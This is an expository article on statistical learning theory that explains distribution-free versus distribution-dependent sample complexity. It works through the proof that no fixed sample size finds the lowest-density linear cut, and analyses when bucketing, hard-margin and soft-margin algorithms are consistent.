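# Distribution-free and distribution-dependent sample complexity: why no fixed sample size finds the lowest-density linear cut

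## Sample size, accuracy and the unknown distribution

Statistical learning theory studies how much data an algorithm needs to produce reliable output. It treats the source of the data, such as the patients who visit a clinic, as a probability distribution unknown to the user. Its basic quantity is the sample complexity of a task, the number of examples that is enough to reach a chosen accuracy with a chosen level of confidence. A bound on that number is distribution-free if it holds for every distribution, and distribution-dependent if it may differ from one distribution to the next.

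A distribution-free bound exists for the task of separating labelled points, such as patients with and without a disease, using a flat boundary that makes few mistakes. The bound goes back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970. A similar task is to find, from unlabelled points, the flat boundary through the origin along which the data are least dense. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2009) proved in *Learning Low-Density Separators* that no such bound exists for this task, but they also gave algorithms that converge to the right boundary for every continuous density with a single lowest-density boundary.

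### Samples, densities and the two kinds of error

P is the unknown distribution and m is the sample size. The m examples come independently from P, and P stays the same when people later use the result. A distribution-free guarantee holds for any P, but it does not cover a change in P between learning and use. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the example of an animal that has learned in the savannah which plants are good to eat and then finds itself in a rain forest.

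When the examples are numbers or points in space, P often has a density, a function f whose integral over any region equals the probability of that region. If f is constant on the interval from 0 to 1, all positions there are equally likely. If f dips to 0.1 around some point, an interval of width 0.001 there has probability of about 0.0001. A sample gives only indirect evidence about f, through the number of points that land in each region.

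No finite sample can guarantee an exact answer, because it may miss rare cases. The theory therefore allows an error of up to ε. A sample can also be very unrepresentative by chance; *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) mentions a sample that consists of the same point repeated. The theory therefore also allows a probability of failure of up to δ, and "confidence" means 1 − δ. These two tolerances give "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning its name. Leslie Valiant introduced the model in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), using a single parameter h for both tolerances. He required an error of at most 1/h with probability at least 1 − 1/h, and noted that two separate parameters would be more precise.

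### Which comes first, the sample size or the distribution

Take an algorithm, and say that it succeeds on a sample if its output lies within ε of the right answer for P.

| Distribution-free bound, m(ε, δ) | Distribution-dependent bound, m(ε, δ, P) |
|---|---|
| For every ε and δ there is an m such that, for every allowed P, the algorithm succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ on samples of size m or more. | For every ε and δ, and for every allowed P, there is an m such that the algorithm succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ on samples of size m or more. |

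The two kinds of bound differ only in where "for every allowed P" appears. In a distribution-free bound, m is fixed before P, whereas in a distribution-dependent bound, m is chosen after P and can be as large as that P requires. The algorithm must be fixed before P in both cases. Otherwise the task would be trivial, since for any P there is an algorithm that ignores the data and outputs the correct answer for that P.

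A distribution-free bound is also a distribution-dependent one. A distribution-dependent bound m(ε, δ, P) gives a distribution-free one only if, for each ε and δ, it stays below some fixed number for all allowed distributions P. A coin can illustrate both the bounded and the unbounded case.

Suppose the coin lands heads with unknown probability p, and the algorithm reports the fraction of heads in m tosses. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the probability that this fraction differs from p by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2mε²). That is at most δ once m reaches ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). With ε and δ both at 0.05, 738 tosses are enough. The formula does not contain p, so 738 is a ceiling for every coin, though some coins, such as one that nearly always lands tails, need far fewer tosses.

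The question is different if the user knows that p is above zero and wants enough tosses to see heads at least once. All m tosses land tails with probability (1 − p)^m. To see heads with 95 percent probability, the user needs 299 tosses if p is 0.01, 2,995 if p is 0.001, and about three million if p is one in a million. The required number is finite for every p above zero, so a distribution-dependent bound exists. There is no distribution-free bound, because for any fixed m, a coin with p = 1/(100m) will show no heads in m tosses with probability at least 99 percent.

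The difference is that the waiting task has no tolerance for missing rare events, while the estimation task allows an error of ε. If a coin lands heads one time in a million, 738 tosses will almost certainly produce no heads, and the algorithm's estimate of 0 will be well within 0.05 of the truth.

In one of Valiant's examples, an urn holds a very large number of marbles of S types, in unknown proportions. No fixed number of draws is enough to see every type with high probability whatever the proportions, because one type may be arbitrarily rare. But if it is enough to see types that together make up at least 99 percent of the urn, the task has a distribution-free bound. With h = 100, 2h(S + ln h) draws succeed with probability above 99 percent. For ten types, that is 2,921 draws.

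Statisticians call an algorithm consistent if, for each allowed P, the probability of missing the right answer by ε or more tends to zero as m grows. This is the case in the right-hand column of the table, where some m is large enough for each P but may depend on P. For example, tossing a coin until heads appears is consistent for every p above zero.

### Linear cuts, classifiers and labels

A linear cut, or hyperplane, is a flat boundary that splits a space in two. It is a point on a line, a line in the plane, and a plane in three-dimensional space. A cut through the origin is called homogeneous, and it consists of the points x with w·x = 0, where w is a unit vector at right angles to the cut.

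Ben-David and colleagues define the density of such a cut as the integral of f over it, and the lowest-density cut w* as the cut with the smallest integral. For data on the interval from 0 to 1, they drop the condition about the origin, so a cut is just a point x and its density is f(x). They mostly judge accuracy by position, using the distance between two points on the interval, or 1 − |w·w*| in higher dimensions, which is 0 if the two cuts coincide and 1 if they are perpendicular. They also consider two other measures, the probability of the region on which the two cuts disagree and the difference between the cuts' densities.

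In the labelled task, each example is a pair (x, y), where x is the input and y is its label, 0 or 1. The distribution P consists of a marginal distribution over the inputs alone and a conditional distribution that gives the chance of each label for a given input. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's papaya example, the marginal distribution determines how often a papaya of a certain colour and hardness turns up, and the conditional distribution determines how likely such a papaya is to taste good. A halfspace is a classifier that labels points by which side of a linear cut they fall on. Its true error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from P.

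The definition of success depends on what the user assumes about the labels. In the realizable setting, some classifier in the chosen class makes no errors, and the algorithm must get its error below ε. The agnostic setting drops this assumption, and the algorithm's error must come within ε of that of the best classifier in the class, however high that error is. The agnostic setting requires much more data. For a finite class of N classifiers, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that ln(N/δ)/ε examples are enough in the realizable setting and 2·ln(2N/δ)/ε² in the agnostic one. With 1,000 classifiers and ε and δ both at 0.05, these bounds give 199 and 8,478 examples. Both bounds are distribution-free, but the realizable bound allows only labels that fit the class, with any marginal distribution.

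Those formulas give no useful bound for halfspaces, because there are infinitely many of them. The measure that replaces N is the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. In the plane, three points that do not lie on one line have eight possible labellings, and a straight line can produce each of them. No set of four points has this property. If the points are the corners of a square, for example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. The VC dimension of halfspaces in the plane is therefore 3. In n dimensions it is n + 1 (Vapnik, 1999, *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*), or n if the cuts must pass through the origin. Linear classifiers have a distribution-free bound because their VC dimension is finite.

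### Two meanings of "uniform"

The word "uniform" has two meanings in this literature, which are easy to confuse because both involve one sample size that works for many cases.

By Bernoulli's theorem, the frequency of an event in a growing sample approaches its probability. In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) asked when this happens for a whole class of events at once on the same sample, so that even the largest gap between frequency and probability shrinks to zero. For classifiers, the event is "this classifier makes a mistake", so uniform convergence means that on one large sample the observed error of every classifier in the class is close to its true error.

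This property justifies the most obvious learning method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks a classifier with the fewest errors on the sample. If every classifier's error rate on the sample is within ε/2 of its true error rate, then the classifier ERM picks has a true error rate within ε of the lowest in the class.

The property can fail in very simple cases. One of Vapnik and Chervonenkis's examples is the class of all open subsets of the interval from 0 to 1, which does not meet their condition. If m sample points are drawn uniformly from the interval, tiny open intervals around each point together form an open set that contains the entire sample. The observed frequency of this set is 1, but its probability can be arbitrarily close to 0, however large m is.

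Uniformity over distributions means that one sample size works for every P, which is different from uniformity over a class of events. The coin estimate is uniform over distributions even though it involves only one event. Conversely, the frequencies of a whole class of events can converge together for one P and not for another. If P puts all its weight on a single point, the frequency of every open set equals its probability from the first example onwards, but the frequencies of open sets do not converge together when all positions are equally likely. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore gave a sufficient condition that does not depend on the distribution and a necessary and sufficient condition that does.

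Ben-David and colleagues call an algorithm for linear cuts "uniformly convergent" if a single sample size m(ε, δ) works for every density in the family, which is uniformity over distributions. Their proof that no algorithm is uniformly convergent does not contradict uniform convergence over hypotheses, which they use to prove that some of their algorithms are consistent. In most other writing, "uniform convergence" on its own refers to hypotheses, but the textbook that Ben-David wrote with Shalev-Shwartz defines it as requiring one sample size for all hypotheses and all distributions.

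### Why anyone wants a bound that ignores the source

The user of a learning algorithm does not know the distribution that generates the data. Valiant assumed that this distribution is "determined arbitrarily by nature", and he required a learning algorithm to work for every possible distribution. *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning*, a survey he wrote with Kearns, Li and a third co-author, explains the problem with assuming particular distributions instead. Statistical pattern recognition could already find approximate rules that way, but nothing ensured that nature followed the assumed distributions.

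Vapnik had a slightly different reason. He wanted one learning machine for many problems, each with its own distribution, so a condition that holds for one given distribution was not enough. *In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013) points out that Vapnik and Chervonenkis's first paper on the subject, from 1968, already described a uniform law of large numbers as necessary for constructing learning algorithms.

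A user can plan a sample size from a distribution-free bound before collecting any data. A distribution-dependent bound contains the unknown distribution P, so the user cannot calculate it in advance, just as someone waiting for a coin to land heads cannot calculate the expected wait without knowing p, the probability of heads. Consistency alone has the same defect, since it guarantees success in the long run without indicating how long that is.

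Distribution-free bounds are pessimistic. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) object that such a bound lets the worst distribution change with the sample size, whereas in practice the source stays fixed while the user gathers more data. In the waiting task, for example, the coin used to show that m tosses are not enough has p = 1/(100m), which shrinks as m grows, but a real coin's p stays the same. Bousquet and colleagues propose asking instead for a speed of learning that holds for every distribution, with constants that may depend on the distribution.

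## Proof that no sample size finds the lowest-density cut for every density

The impossibility proof for the lowest-density cut works like the one for the waiting task, with a narrow notch in the density in place of a small p. The correct cut is at the bottom of the notch. For any sample size m, there is a notch so narrow that m examples will probably give no sign of where it is.

Interest in these cuts comes mostly from tasks where labels are scarce, such as sorting a million documents into two topics with labels for only a hundred. A common assumption is that the boundary between the classes runs through a region with few examples, so the unlabelled documents help to locate it. Transductive support vector machines, for example, look for a hyperplane that makes few mistakes on the labelled points and stays far from the unlabelled ones. In *Minimum Density Hyperplanes*, Pavlidis, Hofmeyr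 and Tasoulis (2015) knew of only one theoretical study, by Ben-David and colleagues (2009), of whether staying far from the sample points leads to the lowest-density cut.

### The problem and its three error measures

The family F₁ contains every probability distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 that has a continuous density, and F_d contains every such distribution on d-dimensional space. The density must be continuous because changing a density at a single point doesn't change the distribution, so the density at x would otherwise not be well defined.

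In the plane, the density of a cut is the integral of f along the line. If the data form one round cloud to the left of the origin and another to the right, the integral is small along the vertical line between the clouds and large along the horizontal line through both. The cut has to pass through the origin because a cut far out in the tail of the data has a density close to zero but leaves all the points on one side. Pavlidis and colleagues drop this condition and instead allow only cuts within a chosen number of standard deviations of the mean.

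An algorithm here is any function that turns a finite sample into a cut. The definition puts no limit on computing time, so a proof that no algorithm succeeds covers every possible method. Ben-David and colleagues measure the error between two cuts in three ways:

- **Position.** The error is 1 − |w·w′| for cuts through the origin, and |x − y| for points on the interval.
- **Probability mass.** The error is the probability of the region that the two cuts assign to different sides. Since it does not matter which side has which name, the measure uses the naming that makes this probability smaller. On the interval, it is the probability of landing between x and y, or of landing outside that stretch if that is smaller.
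- **Density.** The error is the difference between the densities of the two cuts, which is |f(x) − f(y)| on the interval.

The error measures can give very different values. Suppose a density is flat at about 1 except in a notch 0.00001 wide at 0.25, where it falls to zero. An algorithm that outputs 0.251 has a position error of 0.001 and a mass error of about 0.001, but a density error of about 1.

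Under any of the three measures, no algorithm has a sample size m(ε, δ) that works for every density in F₁ with a single lowest point. This is Theorem 5 in the preprint and Theorem 10 in the conference version. The proof needs only one ε and one δ for which every m fails.

### Two densities that differ only in their notches

Let f be flat at height h except for a V-shaped notch of width s centred at 1/4, where f falls in a straight line to zero and rises again. The notch removes area hs/2, so h must be 2/(2 − s) for the total probability to be 1. Let g be the mirror image of f, with its notch at 3/4. Both densities are continuous, and each has a single lowest point, at 1/4 for f and at 3/4 for g. These points are 1/2 apart, so no output can be less than 1/4 away from both.

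It remains to show that samples from f and g look alike. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, measures how alike two sources are. For f and g, the event with the largest difference is that a point lands in the stretch of width s around 1/4, since this is exactly where g is higher than f. Under g, which is flat there, this has probability 2s/(2 − s). Under f it has half that probability, because the V cuts away half the area. The total variation distance, t, is therefore

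t = s/(2 − s).

With s = 0.00001, t is about five in a million.

### From one example to m examples

To compare whole samples from f and g, we draw their points in pairs (X, Y). With probability 1 − t, we draw a single point from the part that the two densities have in common and use it as both X and Y. With probability t, we draw Y from the excess of g over f, which lies around 1/4, and let X be its mirror image 1 − Y. Then X has density f and Y has density g, but the two differ only with probability t.

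Now draw m pairs. All of them match with probability (1 − t)^m, which is at least 1 − m·t. When they match, the algorithm receives the same sample whether the source is f or g, so it gives the same output. (If the algorithm uses random numbers, let it use the same ones in both cases.) That output is at least 1/4 away from the right answer for f or from the right answer for g. The probability of failing on f and the probability of failing on g therefore add up to at least 1 − m·t, and the larger of the two is at least

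½(1 − m·s/(2 − s)).

With m = 1,000 and s = 0.00001, m·t is 0.005, and the algorithm is wrong by at least 1/4 on one of the two densities with probability at least 0.4975. A blind choice between the two notches would fail with probability 0.5, so a thousand examples reduce the failure probability by at most 0.0025.

A million examples would help if the notch kept this width. The product m·t would then be 5, and the formula would no longer give a useful bound. The more exact expression ½(1 − t)^m would still give a lower bound of about 0.34 percent on the failure probability, but a user who accepts failure one time in twenty could tolerate that. With a notch a thousand times narrower, the bound for a million examples is 0.4975 again. A notch of width s = 1/(100m) keeps the failure probability above 0.497 for every m. So for ε = 1/4 and δ = 0.4, no sample size is enough for every density, and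 the theorem holds for the position measure.

Statisticians call this kind of proof a two-point argument, or Le Cam's method, after Lucien Le Cam. In its general form, the two failure probabilities add up to at least 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two whole samples. If a fair coin decides between the two sources, the best possible chance of naming the right one from the sample is ½(1 + TV), according to *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026). For the thousand examples above, this chance is at most 50.25 percent.

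The bound m·t is loose for some pairs of sources. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) compares two pairs of coins for which a single toss gives a distance of 1/m. In the first pair, one coin never lands heads and the other does so with probability 1/m. In the second, both coins are nearly fair, and their probabilities of heads differ by 1/m. With m = 10,000 tosses, the distance between the samples is above 0.63 for the first pair and at most 0.01 for the second. The notched densities resemble the first pair. Nearly every point is useless for telling them apart, but a point near the bottom of one notch almost rules out the density that has its notch there. The evidence therefore grows in proportion to m as long as m is small compared with 1/s, and the bound m·t has the right order of magnitude.

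### The other two measures and higher dimensions

The same pair of densities gives the result for the other two measures. Suppose the source is f and the output is 1/2 or more. The probability of landing between 1/4 and the output and the probability of landing outside that interval are both at least (1 − s)/(4 − 2s), which is just under a quarter, so the mass error is at least that large. The density error is more than 1, because f is zero at 1/4 and has height 2/(2 − s) outside its notch. The case of g is the mirror image. With ε = 0.24, the output therefore fails under all three measures.

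A lecture by Han (2021), *Le Cam's two-point method*, gives a version of the argument that also bounds the average error. If every output's errors on the two sources add up to at least Δ, then the expected error on at least one source is at least (Δ/2)(1 − TV). Here Δ = 1/2, because the distances from any point to 1/4 and to 3/4 add up to at least 1/2. With m = 1,000 and s = 0.00001, any algorithm therefore has an average position error of at least 0.248 on f or on g.

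The theorem is about points on an interval, while the original task is about hyperplanes through the origin. Ben-David and colleagues remark that the negative result also applies to F_d, and the notches carry over. In the plane, let the density at a point be the product of two factors. The first depends only on the distance from the origin and is zero there, which keeps the density continuous. The second depends only on the direction of the line through the point and the origin, with directions from 0 to 180 degrees replacing the interval. Let f have a notch at the horizontal direction and g one at the vertical direction, each covering a fraction s of all directions. The total variation distance is again s/(2 − s). Every line through the origin makes an angle of at least 45 degrees with the lowest-density line of f or of g, so its position error for that density is at least 1 − 1/√2, or about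 0.29. For higher dimensions, multiply this density by any positive continuous density for the remaining coordinates.

### Why two densities cannot force a failure rate near one

The printed proof uses the same two densities and a slightly different calculation. Ben-David and colleagues bound from below the probability that a sample misses both notches. With a notch width of 0.00001 and a thousand examples, that probability is at least 98 percent. On such a sample the algorithm cannot distinguish f from g and does no better than a coin toss, so it fails on one of the two densities with probability at least 49 percent.

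The paper's summary of the argument is looser, stating that with probability more than 1 − δ the output is "bounded away by 1/4 from either 1/4 or 3/4". Taken literally, this is true of every output on every sample, since no point is less than 1/4 from both. If it means that the algorithm fails with probability near one, it is false, because an algorithm that ignores the data and picks 1/4 or 3/4 by tossing a fair coin is right half the time on f and half the time on g. No pair of densities can guarantee a failure probability above one half.

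The slip does not affect the theorem, because a distribution-free bound requires a sample size for every δ, and none exists for δ = 0.4. But the two-notch proof leaves open whether some algorithm could succeed with probability 1/2 on every density, using the same sample size for all of them. A proof with more notches rules this out.

### Many possible notches

Take K evenly spaced positions on the interval, at 1/(2K), 3/(2K) and so on. For each position, consider the density that is flat except for a notch of width s there, with s no larger than 1/K. The total variation distance between each of these K densities and the flat density, which equals 1 everywhere, is slightly less than s/2. By the same pairing of draws, an algorithm gives the same output on m examples from either density, except with probability at most m·s/2.

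On data from the flat density, the output has no connection to the position of any notch. Wherever it falls, it lies within ε of at most 2εK + 1 of the K positions. Averaged over the positions, the probability of being within ε is therefore at most 2ε + 1/K. With notched data in place of flat data, the average probability of success can rise by at most m·s/2, which gives

average success ≤ 2ε + 1/K + m·s/2.

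On at least one of the K densities, the algorithm's probability of success is no higher than its average over all K. With ε = 0.05, K = 1,000, m = 1,000 and s = 0.00001, the three terms are 0.1, 0.001 and 0.005. So for any algorithm there is a notch position for which the algorithm comes within 0.05 of the right answer at most 10.6 percent of the time.

A random pick from the ten points 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 does almost as well, because it has a 10 percent chance of landing within 0.05 of the notch, wherever the notch is. For a fixed m, increasing K and decreasing s makes the last two terms arbitrarily small, which leaves 2ε. No sample size therefore works for any δ below 1 − 2ε, whereas the construction with two notches ruled out only δ below one half.

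The bound has one part for the chance of a lucky guess and one for the information in the data. Lower bounds on average risk commonly have these two parts, and *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (Chen, Guntuboyina and Zhang, 2014) develops the general form. Its bounds combine the "small ball probability", the largest chance that the unknown quantity lies within a given distance of any single guess, with a measure of how much the data reveal about that quantity. Here the small ball probability is about 2ε, and the information is at most m·s/2.

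We choose the hard density after fixing the algorithm, because the average guarantees only that each algorithm has some bad position, which may differ between algorithms. A distribution-free bound allows this order because it must hold for every density. Han uses the same order for a gambler who faces many slot machines. Once the gambler's strategy is fixed, some machine gets few pulls, and Han gives that machine the best payout.

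The result is nearly the same for the mass measure, because on these densities the probability between two points is almost equal to the distance between them. It is much worse for the density measure. For any ε below 1, an output succeeds only if it lies inside the notch, and it can lie in at most one of the K notches because they do not overlap. The average success rate is therefore at most 1/K + m·s/2, or 0.6 percent with the numbers above, and it tends to zero as K grows and s shrinks.

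### No single density stays hard

The theorem does not identify any density on which algorithms fail at every sample size. Suppose a user knows that the source is either f or g, with s fixed at 0.00001, and wants to name it correctly with probability 95 percent. By the bound ½(1 − t)^m, this takes at least about 460,000 examples. An inequality that Avital and colleagues use in their proofs shows that the best test errs with probability at most about ½(1 − s/6)^m, so 1.4 million examples are enough. A notch ten times narrower needs about ten times as many examples, but the number is finite for every width.

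Users normally have no list of two candidates, but the conclusion still holds because consistent algorithms exist for F₁. The theorem implies only that no single bound on the sample size these algorithms need holds for every density in F₁.

The densities in the proof are also unusual. The sides of a notch of width s have a slope of about 2/s, which is 200,000 when s is 0.00001, so a limit on the steepness of the density would exclude them. Few users would regard a gap that removes five millionths of the probability as a boundary between two groups. Its lowest point is still the only correct answer under all three error measures, because the definition of the lowest-density cut does not depend on the width of the low region. A user could instead ask for a strip of width 0.01 whose probability is within ε of the smallest possible. That task has a distribution-free bound, because the observed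 frequencies of all intervals converge uniformly to their probabilities at a rate that does not depend on the distribution.

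## Algorithms that still converge to the lowest-density cut

The search for a low-probability strip has a distribution-free bound, so an algorithm can approach the lowest-density cut by looking for such a strip and narrowing it as the sample grows. For any one density the strip eventually becomes narrow enough, but the sample size this takes depends on the density. Ben-David and colleagues proved that three algorithms that work roughly this way are consistent. Bucketing and the hard-margin rule find cut points on the interval from 0 to 1, and the soft-margin rule finds hyperplanes in any dimension.

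### Bucketing

Bucketing divides the interval into k buckets of equal width, counts the sample points in each, and outputs the midpoint of the emptiest bucket. If several buckets tie, it takes the rightmost. The user fixes in advance how k grows with m. Ben-David and colleagues proved that bucketing is consistent for F₁ if k grows without limit but more slowly than √m.

The proof starts from an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of x*, the lowest point of the density f. Outside it, f is at least some α > f(x*). Let η = α − f(x*). Once the buckets are narrow enough, at least one lies so close to x* that f is below α − η/2 throughout it. That bucket has probability at most (α − η/2)/k, while every bucket outside the neighbourhood has probability at least α/k, so the difference is at least η/(2k). By VC theory, for any fixed confidence, the observed frequencies of all intervals are within a constant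 multiple of 1/√m of their probabilities. If k is small compared with √m, this error is small compared with the difference. The bucket near x* then holds fewer points than any of the buckets outside the neighbourhood, so the algorithm chooses none of those buckets.

For example, the density might be 4/3 on the right half of the interval and V-shaped on the left half, reaching zero at 1/4. With 10,000 points and 20 buckets, the two buckets that meet at 1/4 should hold about 67 points each on average, their neighbours 200 each, and the buckets on the right half 667 each. The algorithm will almost certainly output 0.225 or 0.275, the midpoints of the two buckets that meet at 1/4.

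With 10,000 buckets for the same 10,000 points, each bucket on the right half is empty with probability 0.26, so about 1,300 of them are empty, and the algorithm outputs a point close to 1. Ben-David and colleagues used this density to prove that bucketing fails if k grows faster than m/log m. They left open what happens between the two limits, which for a million points are 1,000 and about 72,000 buckets.

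### Where bucketing stops working

The limit of √m comes from the VC bound, which allows an error of about 1/√m for every interval, however improbable. A count with expected value μ typically differs from μ by only about √μ, so the frequency of a bucket with probability 1/k typically differs from 1/k by about 1/√(km). This is √k times smaller than the error the VC bound allows.

The multiplicative Chernoff bound takes this into account. For a count with expected value μ, the probability of falling to (1 − θ)μ or below is at most exp(−θ²μ/2), and the probability of reaching (1 + θ)μ is at most exp(−θ²μ/(2 + θ)). Set a threshold of m(α − η/4)/k points. A bucket outside the neighbourhood has an expected count of at least mα/k, and the bucket near x* has one of at most m(α − η/2)/k. Each of them ends up on the wrong side of the threshold with probability at most exp(−c·m/k), where c = η²/(32α).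 Adding up over at most k buckets gives

probability of failure ≤ k·exp(−c·m/k).

This tends to zero for every positive c if k grows more slowly than m/log m, so bucketing is consistent up to that rate. In the V-shaped example with a million points and 1,000 buckets, the probability of missing 1/4 by more than about 0.1 is below 0.0001.

Bucketing fails when k = m/ln m. If the density equals 0.5 on the right half of the interval and has its lowest point at 1/4, each bucket on the right half is empty with probability about 1/√m. With a million points, about 36 of the 36,000 buckets there are empty, and the rule for ties selects one of them. The expected number of these empty buckets grows with m, so more data do not help. For k = c·m/ln m with any constant c, a density with a wide stretch at a constant level below c causes the same failure. Bucketing is thus consistent for F₁ exactly when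 k grows without limit and more slowly than m/log m.

The positive half of this answer was implicit in work on density estimation long before 2009. Devroye and Penrod (1984), in *The consistency of automatic kernel density estimates*, reproduce a theorem that Devroye and Wagner published in 1980. It covers density estimates that count the sample points in a window of width h around each position. These estimates converge uniformly to the density if h shrinks to zero and mh/log m grows without limit. With h = 1/k, the second condition becomes k = o(m/log m). The theorem assumes a density uniformly continuous on the whole line, so it needs a small adaptation for densities that jump at the ends of the interval. For histograms, Devroye and Lugosi (2004) cite a 1975 paper by Kim and Van Ryzin on uniform convergence.

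The logarithm arises because a single misleading bucket can determine the output of bucketing. Lugosi and Nobel (1996), in *Consistency of data-driven histogram methods for density estimation and classification*, gave conditions under which the total absolute error of a histogram vanishes. These require the number of cells only to grow more slowly than m, because a few misleading cells hardly affect a total.

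### The widest gap

The hard-margin rule has no parameter to choose. It adds the endpoints 0 and 1 to the sample, sorts the points, and outputs the midpoint of the widest gap between neighbours. Ben-David and colleagues proved that it is consistent for F₁.

The widest gap between m points drawn uniformly from the interval is close to ln m/m, a result that goes back to Paul Lévy in 1939. With a million points, it is about 0.000014, or 14 times the average gap. In a region where the density is f, the widest gap is about ln m/(f·m), so it is wider where the density is lower.

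To turn this into a proof, we can fix a level r that is above the density near x* and below the density everywhere outside a neighbourhood of x*, and use windows of width ln m/(r·m). A window in a region of density f is empty with probability about m^(−f/r), and there are about m windows, up to a logarithmic factor. The expected number of empty windows is therefore about m^(1 − f/r), which tends to infinity where f is below r and to zero where f is above r. So the widest gap lies near x* with probability tending to one. The printed proof instead applies Lévy's formula to all the points in a long stretch as if they were spread evenly, which underestimates the gap in the sparsest part of the stretch.

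This calculation also explains why the hard-margin rule succeeds at a scale where bucketing fails. There are empty stretches all over the interval, and bucketing treats all empty buckets as equal, while the hard-margin rule compares the lengths of the gaps.

### Strips in any dimension

The soft-margin rule outputs the hyperplane through the origin that has the fewest sample points within distance γ. Ben-David and colleagues proved that it is consistent if γ shrinks to zero more slowly than 1/√m, where m is the sample size.

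Let N(w) be the number of points in the strip around the cut w, P(w) the strip's probability, and f̄(w) the density of the cut. The strip has width 2γ, so N(w)/(2γm) is an estimate of f̄(w). Its error splits into two parts:

N(w)/(2γm) − f̄(w) = [N(w)/m − P(w)]/(2γ) + [P(w)/(2γ) − f̄(w)].

The first bracket is the count error, which arises because the sample is finite. The second is the averaging error, which arises because the strip has a width and would remain even if the user knew P exactly.

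Strips have a finite VC dimension because each one is the overlap of two halfspaces. With probability at least 1 − δ, the count error of every strip is therefore at most a constant times √((d + ln(1/δ))/m)/(2γ). This bound is the same for every distribution, and it tends to zero if γ shrinks more slowly than 1/√m. For a million points and γ = 0.01, it is 0.05, ignoring the constant and the factor for d and δ.

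Because f is continuous, the averaging error tends to zero at each cut, but the proof needs it to do so uniformly over all cuts. The printed proof makes an invalid inference from convergence at each cut to uniform convergence, on the grounds that the strip averages are continuous functions of the cut and the cuts form a closed and bounded set. For example, a tent-shaped function of height 1 over the interval from 0 to 2/n is continuous and tends to zero at every point as n grows, but its peak always has height 1.

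The conclusion is nevertheless correct, because the paper places the data in the unit ball. A continuous function on the closed ball is uniformly continuous, so there is a number ω(t), which shrinks to zero with t, such that f differs by at most ω(t) between any two points no more than t apart. Slice the strip into sheets parallel to the cut. The sheet at distance t is a copy of the cut's own disc, shifted by t and slightly smaller. The shift changes f by at most ω(t) at each point, and the missing rim is at most a fraction d·t² of the disc. If M is the largest value of f and B the volume of the unit ball in d − 1 dimensions, then

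|averaging error| ≤ B·(ω(γ) + d·M·γ²).

The right-hand side does not depend on the cut w, so the bound holds for all cuts at once. On an unbounded space, this step would need a condition on the tails, because a continuous density can have ever narrower ridges far from the origin.

To finish the proof, let E be the largest total error over all cuts. The output has the lowest estimated density, so its estimate is no higher than that of w*, and its true density is at most f̄(w*) + 2E. For any neighbourhood of w*, there is an η > 0 such that every cut outside the neighbourhood has density at least f̄(w*) + η. Once 2E is below η, the output must lie inside the neighbourhood.

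### Where the distribution enters

Under the density measure, the output's error is at most 2E. A bound on the count error holds for every distribution, so only the averaging error prevents a distribution-free guarantee. The user has to choose γ without knowing f, and for any γ some densities vary on a much finer scale. In one dimension, if the density falls to zero at the bottom of a notch 0.00001 wide, a strip with γ = 0.01 around that point still has an average density of 99.975 percent of the height outside the notch. More data make the estimate of that average more precise but do not reveal the notch.

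η is a second obstacle under the position measure. Let f be a density that rises linearly, with a very small slope τ, on both sides of its lowest point at 1/4, and let g be its mirror image, with its lowest point at 3/4. Neither density has a notch, and the averaging error is at most τγ. But the total variation distance between f and g is only 0.1875·τ, so with τ = 1/(100m) no algorithm can reliably tell them apart from m points. This pair causes no difficulty under the density measure, because the two cuts differ in density by only τ/2.

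The user can also let the strips shrink faster than the paper allows. The soft-margin rule is consistent whenever γ shrinks more slowly than log m/m, the same condition as for bucketing. This follows from a refined VC bound that gives smaller errors for improbable strips. The bound contains the largest density of any cut, so the count error also depends on the distribution.

### The widest empty strip in higher dimensions

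Ben-David and colleagues proved that the hard-margin rule is consistent on the interval but left higher dimensions open. In higher dimensions, the rule outputs the hyperplane through the origin that is farthest from its nearest sample point. Pavlidis and colleagues still described its consistency as shown only in one dimension. For continuous densities on the unit ball, the argument about empty windows extends to every dimension d ≥ 2.

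As before, let r be above the density of the cuts near w* and below the density of all cuts outside a neighbourhood of w*. Let γ = (d − 1)·ln m/(2r·m), so that the strip around a cut of density f̄ is empty with probability about m^(−(d−1)·f̄/r). Tilting a cut by much less than γ barely changes its strip, so a grid of about m^(d−1) cuts, up to logarithmic factors, represents all cuts. The expected number of empty strips is therefore about m^((d−1)(1 − f̄/r)), which tends to zero away from w*, where f̄ > r, and grows without limit near w*, where f̄ < r.

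A large expected number of empty strips does not guarantee that one exists, because all the strips pass through the origin and overlap there. Two strips at an angle θ share a volume of order γ²/θ. If we keep only cuts that are at least (ln m)³/m apart, the expected number of sample points in the overlap of any two strips is at most of order 1/ln m, so whether one strip is empty is nearly independent of whether another is. Thinning the grid in this way reduces the expected number of empty strips only by logarithmic factors, so by Chebyshev's inequality at least one strip near w* is empty with probability tending to one. The widest empty strip therefore lies near w*, and the hard-margin rule is consistent.

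### The cost of computing the cut

These consistency results don't account for computing time. Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that finding the hyperplane with the largest margin, or with the fewest points around it, is NP-hard if the dimension is part of the input. Karnin, Liberty and colleagues proved this for the largest margin in *On the Furthest Hyperplane Problem and Maximal Margin Clustering* (2011). They also proved that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best margin unless P = NP.

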